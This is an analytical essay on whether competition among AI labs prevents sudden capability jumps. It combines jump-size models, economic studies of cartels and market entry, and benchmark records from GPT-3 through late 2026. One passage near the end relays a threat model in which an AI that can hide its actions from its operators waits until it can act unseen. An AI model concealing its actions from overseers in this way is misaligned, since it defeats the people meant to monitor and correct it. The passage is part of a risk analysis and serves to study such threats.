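The columns use different units, so only numbers in the same column can be compared. The last column looks worse than it is, because adding labs also speeds up progress, so the same gap represents less time. Suppose a round lasts six months and every lab learns the winner's method before the next round starts. Each round then raises the record by the best result, and dividing the gap by the average monthly rise converts it to months. The same assumptions give the chance of a jump. A round with twice the usual progress is a jump of six months, and one with five times the usual progress is a jump of two years.

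| | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with 5 labs | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 3.0 months |
| Lead with 20 labs | 0.3 months | 1.7 months | 3.0 months |
| Chance of a six-month jump in a round, 5 labs | none | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of a six-month jump in a round, 20 labs | none | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance of a two-year jump in a round, 5 labs | none | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 80 |

Measured in time, the Pareto lead is 1/*a* of a round however many labs take part. With *a* at 2, that is half a round. If *a* were 1.1, the lead would be about five and a half months.

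The shape of the distribution matters much more than the number of labs. Going from five labs to twenty cuts the chance of a six-month jump by about two-thirds in the exponential case but doesn't change it in the Pareto case. With five labs and two rounds a year, a two-year jump would come about once in 9,000 years in the exponential case and about once in 40 years in the Pareto case.

This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which extra effort always made the biggest discovery a smaller share of progress. But that calculation added up all the discoveries, while this one counts only the best result. AI research is somewhere in between, since labs can combine many small training improvements in one model but can't easily combine two different designs for the whole model. The more that results add up, the more an extra lab should help smooth progress.

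The number of bets also differs from the number of labs. Five labs that make ten bets each have the same chance of finding something large as two labs that make 25 each. The best result, and therefore the size of any jump, would be the same on average. But the second-best result is more likely to belong to the winner too, which leaves its nearest rival further behind. With many bets in total and exponential results, the expected gap between the best lab and its nearest rival, as a multiple of the average result, is

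$$k \ln\!\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)$$

for *k* equal labs. That is 1.39 for two labs, 1.22 for three, 1.12 for five and 1.05 for ten. Merging five labs into two without cutting research would therefore lengthen the typical lead by about a quarter and leave the jumps alone. That is probably too kind to mergers, because two managements are likely to consider fewer kinds of bet than five.

### Which model fits AI

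Real progress presumably combines a common trend, set by chips and budgets, with luck, which puts individual labs ahead of or behind that trend. Several kinds of evidence would show which matters more.

One check is to plot how much each new record improves on the last against the time between them. If the labs are on a shared curve, a two-month wait should produce a gain of about 2.5 points and a four-month wait about 5. If luck dominates, the length of the wait will poorly predict the gain.

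If luck does matter, the next question is how common large results are. One way to tell is to average how far gains of more than 2 points exceed 2, then average how far gains of more than 4 points exceed 4. If results have a ceiling, the average excess falls as the cut-off rises. If they follow an exponential distribution, it stays the same. If they follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, it doubles when the cut-off doubles.

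With five equal labs and pure luck, the same lab would win two rounds in a row only a fifth of the time. A lab that keeps winning probably has more computing power or better researchers, and neither model includes such advantages.

The trouble is that public records are short. With five labs and six-month rounds, six years of progress is only twelve rounds. The chance of seeing no six-month jump in that time is about 53% if results are exponential and 40% if they are Pareto. A smooth record since 2020 would therefore hardly distinguish the two, though they imply very different risks of a two-year jump. (A uniform distribution would fit a smooth record best of all, but it is hard to see why research results should have a fixed ceiling.)

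Labs hold much better evidence. Each one runs hundreds of experiments a year, and a list of how much computing power each successful experiment saved would be long enough for the test of excesses. As far as outsiders know, nobody has compiled such a list, but evaluators who work inside a lab could ask for one. Even with one, small experiments might reveal little about large bets.

### Cartels and market experiments

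Economists have long studied how many competitors are enough, but they have measured prices, collusion or the rate of innovation. None of the research in the rest of this section measures the size of jumps. It is mainly relevant to one step of the competition argument, the claim that each developer takes an improvement as soon as it can. A lab that saves up gains for one big release is a little like a company that holds back output to keep prices high, since either can lose business to a rival by holding back. Economic research can't show how large the discoveries still to be made are.

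In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, Selten (1973) used a theoretical model to look for the point at which a group of competitors becomes too large to cooperate. Identical firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm first decides whether to join talks about a cartel. Those that join propose limits on output, which become binding if every member of a group proposes the same ones. Then all the firms choose how much to sell.

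The result depends on how well a firm does by staying out. In the units that Selten uses, the largest profit the whole industry can make is 1/4, so if all *n* firms join, each gets 1/(4*n*). If one firm stays out, the others still limit their output to push the price up, and the outsider can sell as much as it likes at that price. It earns 1/16. Joining is at least as good as staying out only if

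$$\frac{1}{4n} \geq \frac{1}{16}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \leq 4$$

With five firms, each member of a cartel of all five would earn 1/20, while a firm that stayed out would earn 1/16, so the full cartel is unstable. Each firm then decides at random whether to join, and some cartel still forms about 22% of the time, usually with four members and one outsider. With six firms, a cartel forms about 1% of the time. The dividing line is at five because the model assumes linear costs and demand. Selten expected most markets to have such a line, though not always at five.

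Under proposals for a joint slowdown, a lab that stays out gains from the others' restraint, and with five leading labs the gain might be just large enough to tempt one of them. The comparison with Selten's firms has two weaknesses. His firms' agreements are enforceable, while the White House accord isn't, so real labs may find it harder to cooperate. But his firms care only about profit, while labs that fear an accident have a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on what the others earn.

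In experiments where people can't sign binding agreements, collusion breaks down with fewer firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, had people act as firms in markets of two to five sellers, each choosing how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding output down. Groups of three tended to produce the amount theory predicts when each firm pursues its own profit, and groups of four or five never settled into collusion.

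Real firms deal with each other for years, while most experiments last no more than an hour or two. To test whether this difference matters, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Two-firm markets gradually drifted into collusion, as earlier researchers had found, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Their average output always stayed above the level expected if each firm pursued only its own profit.

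The finding that firms collude more when there are fewer of them has held up fairly well. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies in which pairs colluded more than larger groups. In one, collusion increased when the number of firms fell from six to four and again from four to two. In another, the difference in collusion between two firms and three wasn't statistically significant among participants who were managers.

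Most of these results come from experimental markets where the players couldn't talk to each other. The heads of AI labs publish essays, answer each other in public and meet at the White House, which ought to make coordination easier. But they also have much more than output to hide. If a lab secretly starts a training run, the others may take months to notice, whereas players in these experiments usually see each period's results as soon as it ends.

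The experiments are mildly reassuring about whether competition will smooth progress. Four or five labs are probably too many to hold back improvements by tacit agreement, though two might manage it. The same result suggests that the labs would struggle to slow down together without a law.

### Dentists and tyre dealers

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, counted the doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated local markets, typically county seats in the western United States. Every town was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people, so most customers had to shop locally.

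They couldn't observe profits in most of these trades, so they inferred them from the size of the towns. Suppose a town of 2,000 people is just large enough to support one dentist. If a second dentist charged the same prices and had the same costs, a town of 4,000 could support both. If two dentists appear only in towns of 6,000 or more, each needs 3,000 people, presumably because competition has reduced the profit on each patient.

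A lone doctor needed a town of 700 to 900 people. In one version of the estimates, two doctors each needed almost twice as many people as a lone doctor. A third doctor raised the number each needed by another 10%, and a fourth didn't raise it. Tyre dealers followed a similar pattern, while plumbers each needed about the same number of people however many plumbers there were. Across the five trades, nearly all the change in competition came with the second and third firms.

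The method has known problems. Later firms may have higher costs, and Bresnahan and Reiss found signs that they do. Higher costs would also raise the number of customers a firm needs. In standard models of competition, this measure can also rise at first even when competition hasn't become tougher, so the figures for the second firm are less reliable than those for later firms.

A telephone survey collected prices for one common size of tyre from 165 dealers. After adjusting for brand, expected mileage and local wages, prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one. The difference appeared between towns with two dealers and towns with three. Prices in towns with one and two dealers were statistically indistinguishable, as were prices in towns with three, four and five.

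The survey also included calls to dealers around San Jose, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where there were more than 200 listings. Prices there were another 20% lower than in the five-dealer towns. Without that comparison, three dealers would have looked like enough, though some of the gap could reflect other differences between a big city and a small town, such as how many tyres each shop sells.

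The tyre survey therefore shows that a plateau across a few competitors doesn't rule out gains from many more. Prices were about the same with three dealers as with five, but much lower with a few hundred. Likewise, if progress at the AI frontier were as smooth with three leading labs as with five, fifty labs might still make a difference. Labs also differ from tyre dealers because a new dealer sells tyres that already exist and lowers the price. A new lab might do that too, but it could also find something that the others have missed, which the data from these 202 markets don't measure.

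### Hard disks and processors

Hard disks are a closer comparison to AI, because the product improves quickly and researchers can measure the improvement. More than a dozen companies made them in the mid-1990s, but since about 2012 only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba have. The data that fits on a given area of disk roughly doubled every year around 2000, and in recent years it has grown by perhaps 10 to 15% annually. Progress slowed as companies left, much as it did in chipmaking, but the number of companies can't be the whole explanation. Engineers were also approaching the size at which magnetic grains lose their data, and flash memory was taking over laptop storage, which reduced the reward for better disks.

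Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tried to separate the effect of competition from such changes. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon built a mathematical model of the two companies and their customers and fitted it to prices, market shares, research spending and chip speeds from 1993 to 2004. They then removed AMD from the model.

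In the simulation without AMD, the best processors improved 4.2% faster. Intel spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, compared with about $0.8 billion for the two companies combined in the simulation with AMD. Prices were about 50% higher without AMD, and buyers were $12 billion a year worse off despite the better chips.

A monopolist innovates in this model because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel's sales depended mainly on people finding their old chips too slow. Its main competition was therefore the Intel chips already in use. A monopolist also keeps more of the money from each upgrade because no rival forces prices down.

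This reason is weaker for AI. Customers pay for access to a model by the month or by the amount they use, and they don't own last year's model the way they own an old computer. Goettler and Gordon also found that two competitors would innovate faster than one if enough first-time buyers kept entering the market, or if buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price. AI companies were gaining new customers quickly in 2026, and many of those customers wanted the best model, so the AI market looks more like the cases in which a rival speeds up innovation. Christiano's argument strictly requires only that somebody take the small steps, though, and in the simulation Intel kept taking them even without a rival.

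The model is more informative about how far one company can pull ahead. Intel and AMD licensed many of their inventions to each other, so whichever company was behind could catch up more easily. When the simulation paired two identical companies with this advantage, they were usually level or one step apart, where a step is an improvement of about 20%. When Goettler and Gordon removed the advantage, the two competed hard at first, but one eventually pulled ahead. Once the other was seven steps behind, it stopped innovating, and the leader then slowed down too. Innovation was fastest when the advantage was about 40% as large as they had estimated for the real companies, and two competitors then innovated 11% faster than a monopolist.

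AI labs have no such licences, but knowledge still spreads between them when researchers change employers, developers publish methods, and lagging labs train on the outputs of leading labs' models. If the comparison holds, this spread helps keep the labs close enough that they all think it worthwhile to compete. Stopping it completely might leave one lab far ahead, with less reason to hurry.

In the simulation, a company either improves its chip by one fixed-size step each quarter or doesn't improve it at all. The simulation therefore couldn't have shown large jumps even if removing AMD would have caused them.

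The raw data are more useful here, because real quarterly gains varied. The speed of Intel's best chip rose by an average of 10.2% a quarter and AMD's by 11%. In more than a fifth of quarters there was no improvement, and in nearly a fifth the gain was over 20%. For Intel, a gain of 20% in one quarter was a jump of

$$J = \frac{\ln 1.20}{\ln 1.102} - 1 \approx 0.9 \text{ quarters}$$

or a bit under three months, and no jump at all if the quarter before had brought no improvement.

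The gains were also about as uneven as an exponential distribution would predict. Its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) equals its average, while that of a uniform distribution starting at zero is only 58% of its average. For processors, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average gain. The match is loose because some of that spread comes from quarters in which neither company released anything better, and 48 quarters are too few to rule out a distribution with rarer, larger gains. But for twelve years, a market with two serious competitors moved mostly in steps worth a few months of progress or less.

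## How large the steps at the frontier have been since 2020

Frontier AI has a much shorter record than computer processors, but the number of competitors has changed a lot in that time. In 2020 one company was seriously trying to build very large language models. In 2023 it was well ahead of two or three pursuers, and since 2024 between two and six labs have usually been close to the best score. If competition makes progress smoother, the steps should have become smaller as more labs caught up.

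### GPT-3, when one lab was trying

In May 2020, Tom Brown and his colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. Between the two, Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google trained one with 11 billion, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as the largest of these.

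Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could all have built GPT-3. An outside estimate put the cost of the training run at $4.6 million, a trivial sum for them, and Google and Nvidia designed their own chips. They probably doubted that size alone would help much, and they had some evidence for that view. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, Nvidia's model scored 66.5%, and Microsoft's, which was twice the size, scored only 68.0%.

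GPT-3 scored 76.2% on the same test. The record had risen from GPT-2's 63.2% in February 2019 to 68.0% a year later, or about 4.7 points a year. The formula for the size of a jump gives

$$J = \frac{76.2 - 68.0}{4.7} - 0.3 \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

GPT-3 did even better, at 86.4%, when its prompt included a few solved examples, but the earlier models had no such help.

The step looks smaller when compared with the increase in model size instead of the time that had passed. Going from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters is 3.4 doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, that should have added about 5 points, and GPT-3 added 8. On this one test, most of the step came from OpenAI's willingness to pay for a much larger model than anyone else had tried. Christiano similarly attributes AlphaGo's jump to a sudden increase in spending.

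DeepMind had a larger model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper. It trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. Outsiders would have thought rivals took well over a year to catch up, because AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released its model with 178 billion parameters in August 2021.

### GPT-4's year at the top

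OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to Epoch AI, it held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. No later model up to June 2026 led for even 100 days.

The index's scale is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a point has no meaning outside the index. Gains are easier to understand as months of progress. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 points and a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has 113.0. Epoch AI put the pace before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, so GPT-4's 13.2-point gain equals about 20 months of progress. GPT-4 came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT, which put it about 16 months ahead of that pace.

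At the extremes of both models' 90% ranges, the gain could have been as small as 3 points, almost no jump, or as large as 25, a jump of nearly three years. The pace of 8 points a year includes GPT-4's own contribution, so progress before GPT-4 was probably slower, which would make the jump larger.

No other lab came within five points of GPT-4 on the index during 2023. Anthropic's best model that year, Claude Instant, scored 121.1. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December and claimed it beat GPT-4 on most academic tests, but Epoch's list has no score for it. If Google's claim was fair, a rival matched GPT-4 after about nine months instead of a year. Claude 3 Opus then took the record by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

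OpenAI said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months testing it and making it safer. The company therefore had the model for about a year and a half before any rival's public model scored higher.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI compared its gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 and found dramatic improvements both times, on the benchmarks that people cared about in each period. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4 on the index, but nine other models had set records in between, and GPT-5 beat the last of them by only 2.5 points. Outsiders therefore saw much more of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as it happened than they had of the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

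### Seventeen records in 27 months

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top score between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. In its September table, OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records, Anthropic three and Google two. The top score passed from one company to another only nine times, because labs often broke their own records. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* overstated the rivalry when it reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times.

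OpenAI held the record for much longer than any one of its models did. It held it for 200 days from September 2024, 216 days from April 2025 and 180 days from December 2025. Meta and SpaceXAI, the other two leading labs, never held the record.

How long a model holds the record also doesn't measure how far ahead it is, because it can keep the record for seven weeks while a rival is only days from matching it.

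The table below shows the six largest of the 17 steps. The third column counts the labs, including the record-holder, whose best model was within five points of the record just before the new model came out. The last two columns apply the formula at Epoch's two rates, about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

| Model | Release | Labs within five points | Gain in points | Months since the last record | Jump at 8 points a year | Jump at 15 points a year |
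|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 6 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 months | 2.6 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.9 months | 1.7 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | – | 0.9 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | – | 0.8 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – | 0.1 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | – | 1.4 months |

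OpenAI released its first two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the same day. o1-preview scored slightly lower, 5.8 points above the old record. The size of their jump depends heavily on which earlier trend we compare it with. In the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last record-holder before o1-mini, the record rose by only 3 points a year. AI Impacts' method, applied strictly to that period, would make o1-mini a jump of two years' progress. But progress in that period was slow partly because it followed GPT-4's large step.

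Models without reasoning offer another comparison, since labs kept improving them until early 2025. Epoch finds that they gained 6 points a year, and its trend line for them was at about 132.6 when o1-mini appeared. That model scored 4 points higher, which put it about eight months ahead of the trend. Seven or eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of its lead, although nobody can measure it precisely.

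After o1, the record kept rising at about 14 points a year, so late 2024 looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated jump. Epoch also found that progress accelerated by 40% in October 2024 on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, judged by the time it takes a human. AI Impacts' rule is to adopt the faster rate after two surprises in a row. By that rule, o1-mini and o1 were jumps of seven and six months, and no later step until June 2026 was larger than about a month and a half.

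DeepSeek matched o1-preview within 130 days, so OpenAI's advantage from the new method was short.

### Luck or a shared curve

The 11 records after o1 allow a rough test of whether gains came from luck or from steady progress along a shared curve. On a shared curve, a longer wait should produce a larger gain. Across the 11 steps, however, the correlation between waiting time and gain was slightly negative, at about −0.25. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.0 points after 104 days, while o3 gained 2.4 points after 16 days.

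That seems to favour luck, but measurement error could produce the same result. The average gain was 1.8 points, and the 90% ranges for recent models extend 2 or 3 points either side of the score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The index also changes as Epoch adds benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the summer data and 0.8 points behind in September.

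The test for how common large gains are is equally inconclusive. Among the 17 steps, those of more than 2 points exceeded 2 by an average of 1.5, and those of more than 4 exceeded 4 by an average of 2.3. That increase is between what exponential and Pareto distributions would produce. But only two steps were larger than 4 points, and both came from one lab using one new method.

The lab that already held the record set the next one in eight of the 17 cases, far more than the fifth we would expect from five equal labs. Luck among equal labs can't explain this, and OpenAI probably had an advantage in computing power, talent or both.

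### From June to November 2026

Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5 points from June. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 164 at the start of September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 within days. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave 165.3 for that week, so Astra was less than a point above the trend.

By mid-November the top score was about 174, while the trend line was at 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. If a single release accounted for the whole eight-point gain over Astra, it was a jump of four to five months and the largest since o1. But several strong models came out in those weeks, including Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gain may have come in smaller steps.

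New scores are also less reliable than old ones, because Epoch AI scores a model with results on as few as four benchmarks. Even so, the November figure is a reason not to conclude that large steps ended with o1.

The year's total wasn't surprising. In March 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* considered 170 to 175 the most likely range, with a probability of 29%. But forecasters can predict the year's total correctly without knowing whether it will come in two steps or ten.

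### Mythos Preview, in cyber skills and overall

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is the strongest recent evidence for a jump. AISI found the model well above the earlier trend in its cyber tests, and Epoch put it about seven months ahead on a combination of cyber benchmarks. Some critics replied that the model's general ability was close to trend.

Mythos Preview was a large step in one dangerous skill and a modest one on average. Epoch's public index has no score for it, but scaling01's rough estimate puts it about level with Fable 5, at 162.5 points. The trend line was at about 159.6 in mid-April, so the model was 2.9 points, or two and a half months, ahead of it. That is well inside Epoch's 90% range, which reached 164.

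Anthropic tracked the model's progress with its own version of the index, which, according to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, covers about 300 models and relies mostly on Anthropic's private benchmarks. Few models have results on both the private and the public tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic could see whether its own progress had sped up, but outsiders had to guess.

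The size of a step also depends on the date we choose. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, when the public record was 156.2, set 19 days earlier. Dated from then, a score of 162.5 is a step of 6.3 points in 19 days, which makes a jump of between four and five months. On the public record, the same progress appears as three smaller gains: 2.3 points when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March, 3.2 when it released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and 0.8 when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

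Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before June. The spike doesn't measure how much the model's ability improved, because the number of flaws found also depends on how many people are looking and how much computing power they use. A model slightly better than its predecessor could cause a similar spike if it were the first one worth running widely.

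### GPT-6 Astra on three tests

Astra was almost exactly on trend on the general index, but some of its individual results looked like very large steps. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI system learns unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. Six weeks later Astra scored 62.7%.

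It is hard to say how far ahead of trend that was, because it depends on how we draw the trend. The record rose by about 7.4 percentage points a month from March to July. If that linear trend had continued, Astra's gain would have taken 4.4 months, so it came about three months early.

A straight line makes little sense for a percentage, however, since it would pass 100% within a year or so. A common alternative is to track the odds, the share of points a model earns divided by the share it misses. From March to July the odds rose from about 0.005 to 0.43, or roughly threefold a month. At that pace they would have risen 4.5-fold in the next six weeks. Astra's odds were 1.68, or 3.9 times Opus 5's, so Astra was slightly below this trend.

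The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* compares the 62.7% on the standard interface with 99.9% on a setup that uses OpenAI's methods for managing what the model remembers. Only the lower score is comparable with other models' results. On the odds curve, 99.9% would be a jump of more than five months, but part of that jump would come from the harness, and rival models might also have scored higher with harnesses built for them.

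Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, followed a different pattern. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. According to OpenAI's figures, as reproduced by Vellum, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, and Opus 5 scored 73.2%. Anthropic had already made most of the improvement in June. Astra solved about four more problems than the Fable models on a test of about forty, leaving only about one unsolved.

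Cyber tests have run into the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits software flaws, so the test can't register any later jump. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Those flaws may be harder, and the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

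Progress on ordinary computer tasks was routine. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, against 65.7% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needed about half as much time per task.

Even a general index can show a large step or almost none for the same model, depending on the version used. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra level with Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On an earlier version of the index, reported by noze, Astra came fourth and beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points.

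### Steep tests and thresholds

The ECI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

The number *a* is the benchmark's steepness. Suppose *D* is 160 and *a* is 0.5. A model with a capability of 157 scores 18%, and one with 163 scores 82%. That six-point difference in capability is about five months of ordinary progress. If *a* were 0.1, the scores would be 43% and 57%, and the difference would not look like a jump. Steep benchmarks attract headlines, but they are useful for only a short time because most models score close to 0% or 100% on them.

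Success rates on long tasks tend to rise steeply with modest improvements at each step, because every step has to work. In a 32-step attack, such as the one in an AISI simulated network, a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 73%.

Such a leap is more than an artefact, because a bank cares whether the whole attack succeeds. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2021. He predicted that people would always be able to find, in hindsight, earlier systems that foreshadowed a decisive one, but he expected smooth progress in the technology to produce sudden changes in its effects. One example from his exchange with Christiano is that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, while one that can hide everything can act. A smooth index is therefore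 compatible with much of what he fears, but it is evidence against the separate claim that one lab will suddenly be far better than everyone else at most things.

Narrow tests can also exaggerate a step if the comparison leaves out the record-holder. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November, while Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims only that the model beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Some of those systems presumably still scored higher, in which case the record didn't move.

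Fable 5.2's other gains were smaller. It beat Astra by 4.4 points on a coding benchmark and came second to Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi thought the model was clearly worth using for very hard or long tasks but not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

Safety measures now affect benchmark scores too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between counting Fable 5's refusals as failures and letting an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Outsiders couldn't evaluate Mythos 5, the version without the same restrictions, because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. A lab's best model may therefore look weaker than it is, particularly in cybersecurity and biology,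 where a jump would be most dangerous.

Dating models by release can also make a jump look smaller, as it does for o3. OpenAI announced o3 with test results on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1 to developers, but didn't release o3 until April 2025. Dated by its release, o3 was a jump of about a month and a half. Dated by its announcement, it beat a three-day-old record by 4.4 points, a jump of about three and a half months. (The April model may have differed somewhat from the one OpenAI had announced.) Gopher, GPT-4, o3 and Mythos Preview are four cases in which progress inside a lab came months earlier than the public record suggests.

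### Were steps smaller when more labs competed?

At first sight, the steps since 2020 suggest that a handful of labs can be enough competition to rule out sudden jumps. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each probably more than a year ahead of trend, and OpenAI was then the only lab training models on that scale. After o1, two to five labs were close to the record, and the largest step through September 2026 was about a month and a half ahead of trend. This is roughly what Christiano would expect.

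The steps in between fit this pattern less well. Just before o1-mini, six labs were within five points of the record, more than before any other large step, but o1-mini was still a jump of about seven months. Google, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral had similar models at the time, and DeepSeek had already published a related technique, but none of them released a reasoning model first. The labs' scores may have been close only because they were all doing the same thing.

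From 2025 on, the size of the steps doesn't seem to depend on the number of close rivals. Steps were 2.5 and 2.8 points with five labs near the record, 2.4 with four and 3.2 with three. These differences are smaller than the errors in the scores.

Another way to test the effect of rivals is to keep only OpenAI's models in the record. After o1, the largest jump would then be GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, which beat OpenAI's previous best by 4.8 points after 65 days. At 15 points a year, that is a jump of 1.7 months, compared with 1.4 months for the largest jump when all the labs are included. Rivals' releases therefore did very little to smooth the public record directly, because OpenAI was releasing models so often.

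Without competitors, OpenAI might have released a model once a year and kept the improvements for itself. GPT-5.2 Pro came out three weeks after Google took the record with Gemini 3 Pro, and press reports at the time described Sam Altman urging his staff to respond quickly. To decide whether competition prevents jumps, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done alone, which we can't observe.

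Several other things changed along with the number of labs. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the labs had to build much larger computing clusters. Reasoning training lets a lab release a better version every couple of months without a new giant training run. Total spending also grew enormously, which in Christiano's account would smooth progress even if one company did all of it. Causation could also run the other way, with more labs near the frontier because recent improvements were small enough to copy.

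OpenAI also made all the largest steps before 2026: GPT-3, GPT-4, and o1-mini and o1 together. These steps might reflect one company's unusual willingness to make large bets more than the number of its competitors.

Three episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart. They fell within about four and a half years, or roughly two every three years. If large steps kept arriving at random at that rate and competition did nothing to smooth them, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none in the 18 months between o1 and Fable 5.
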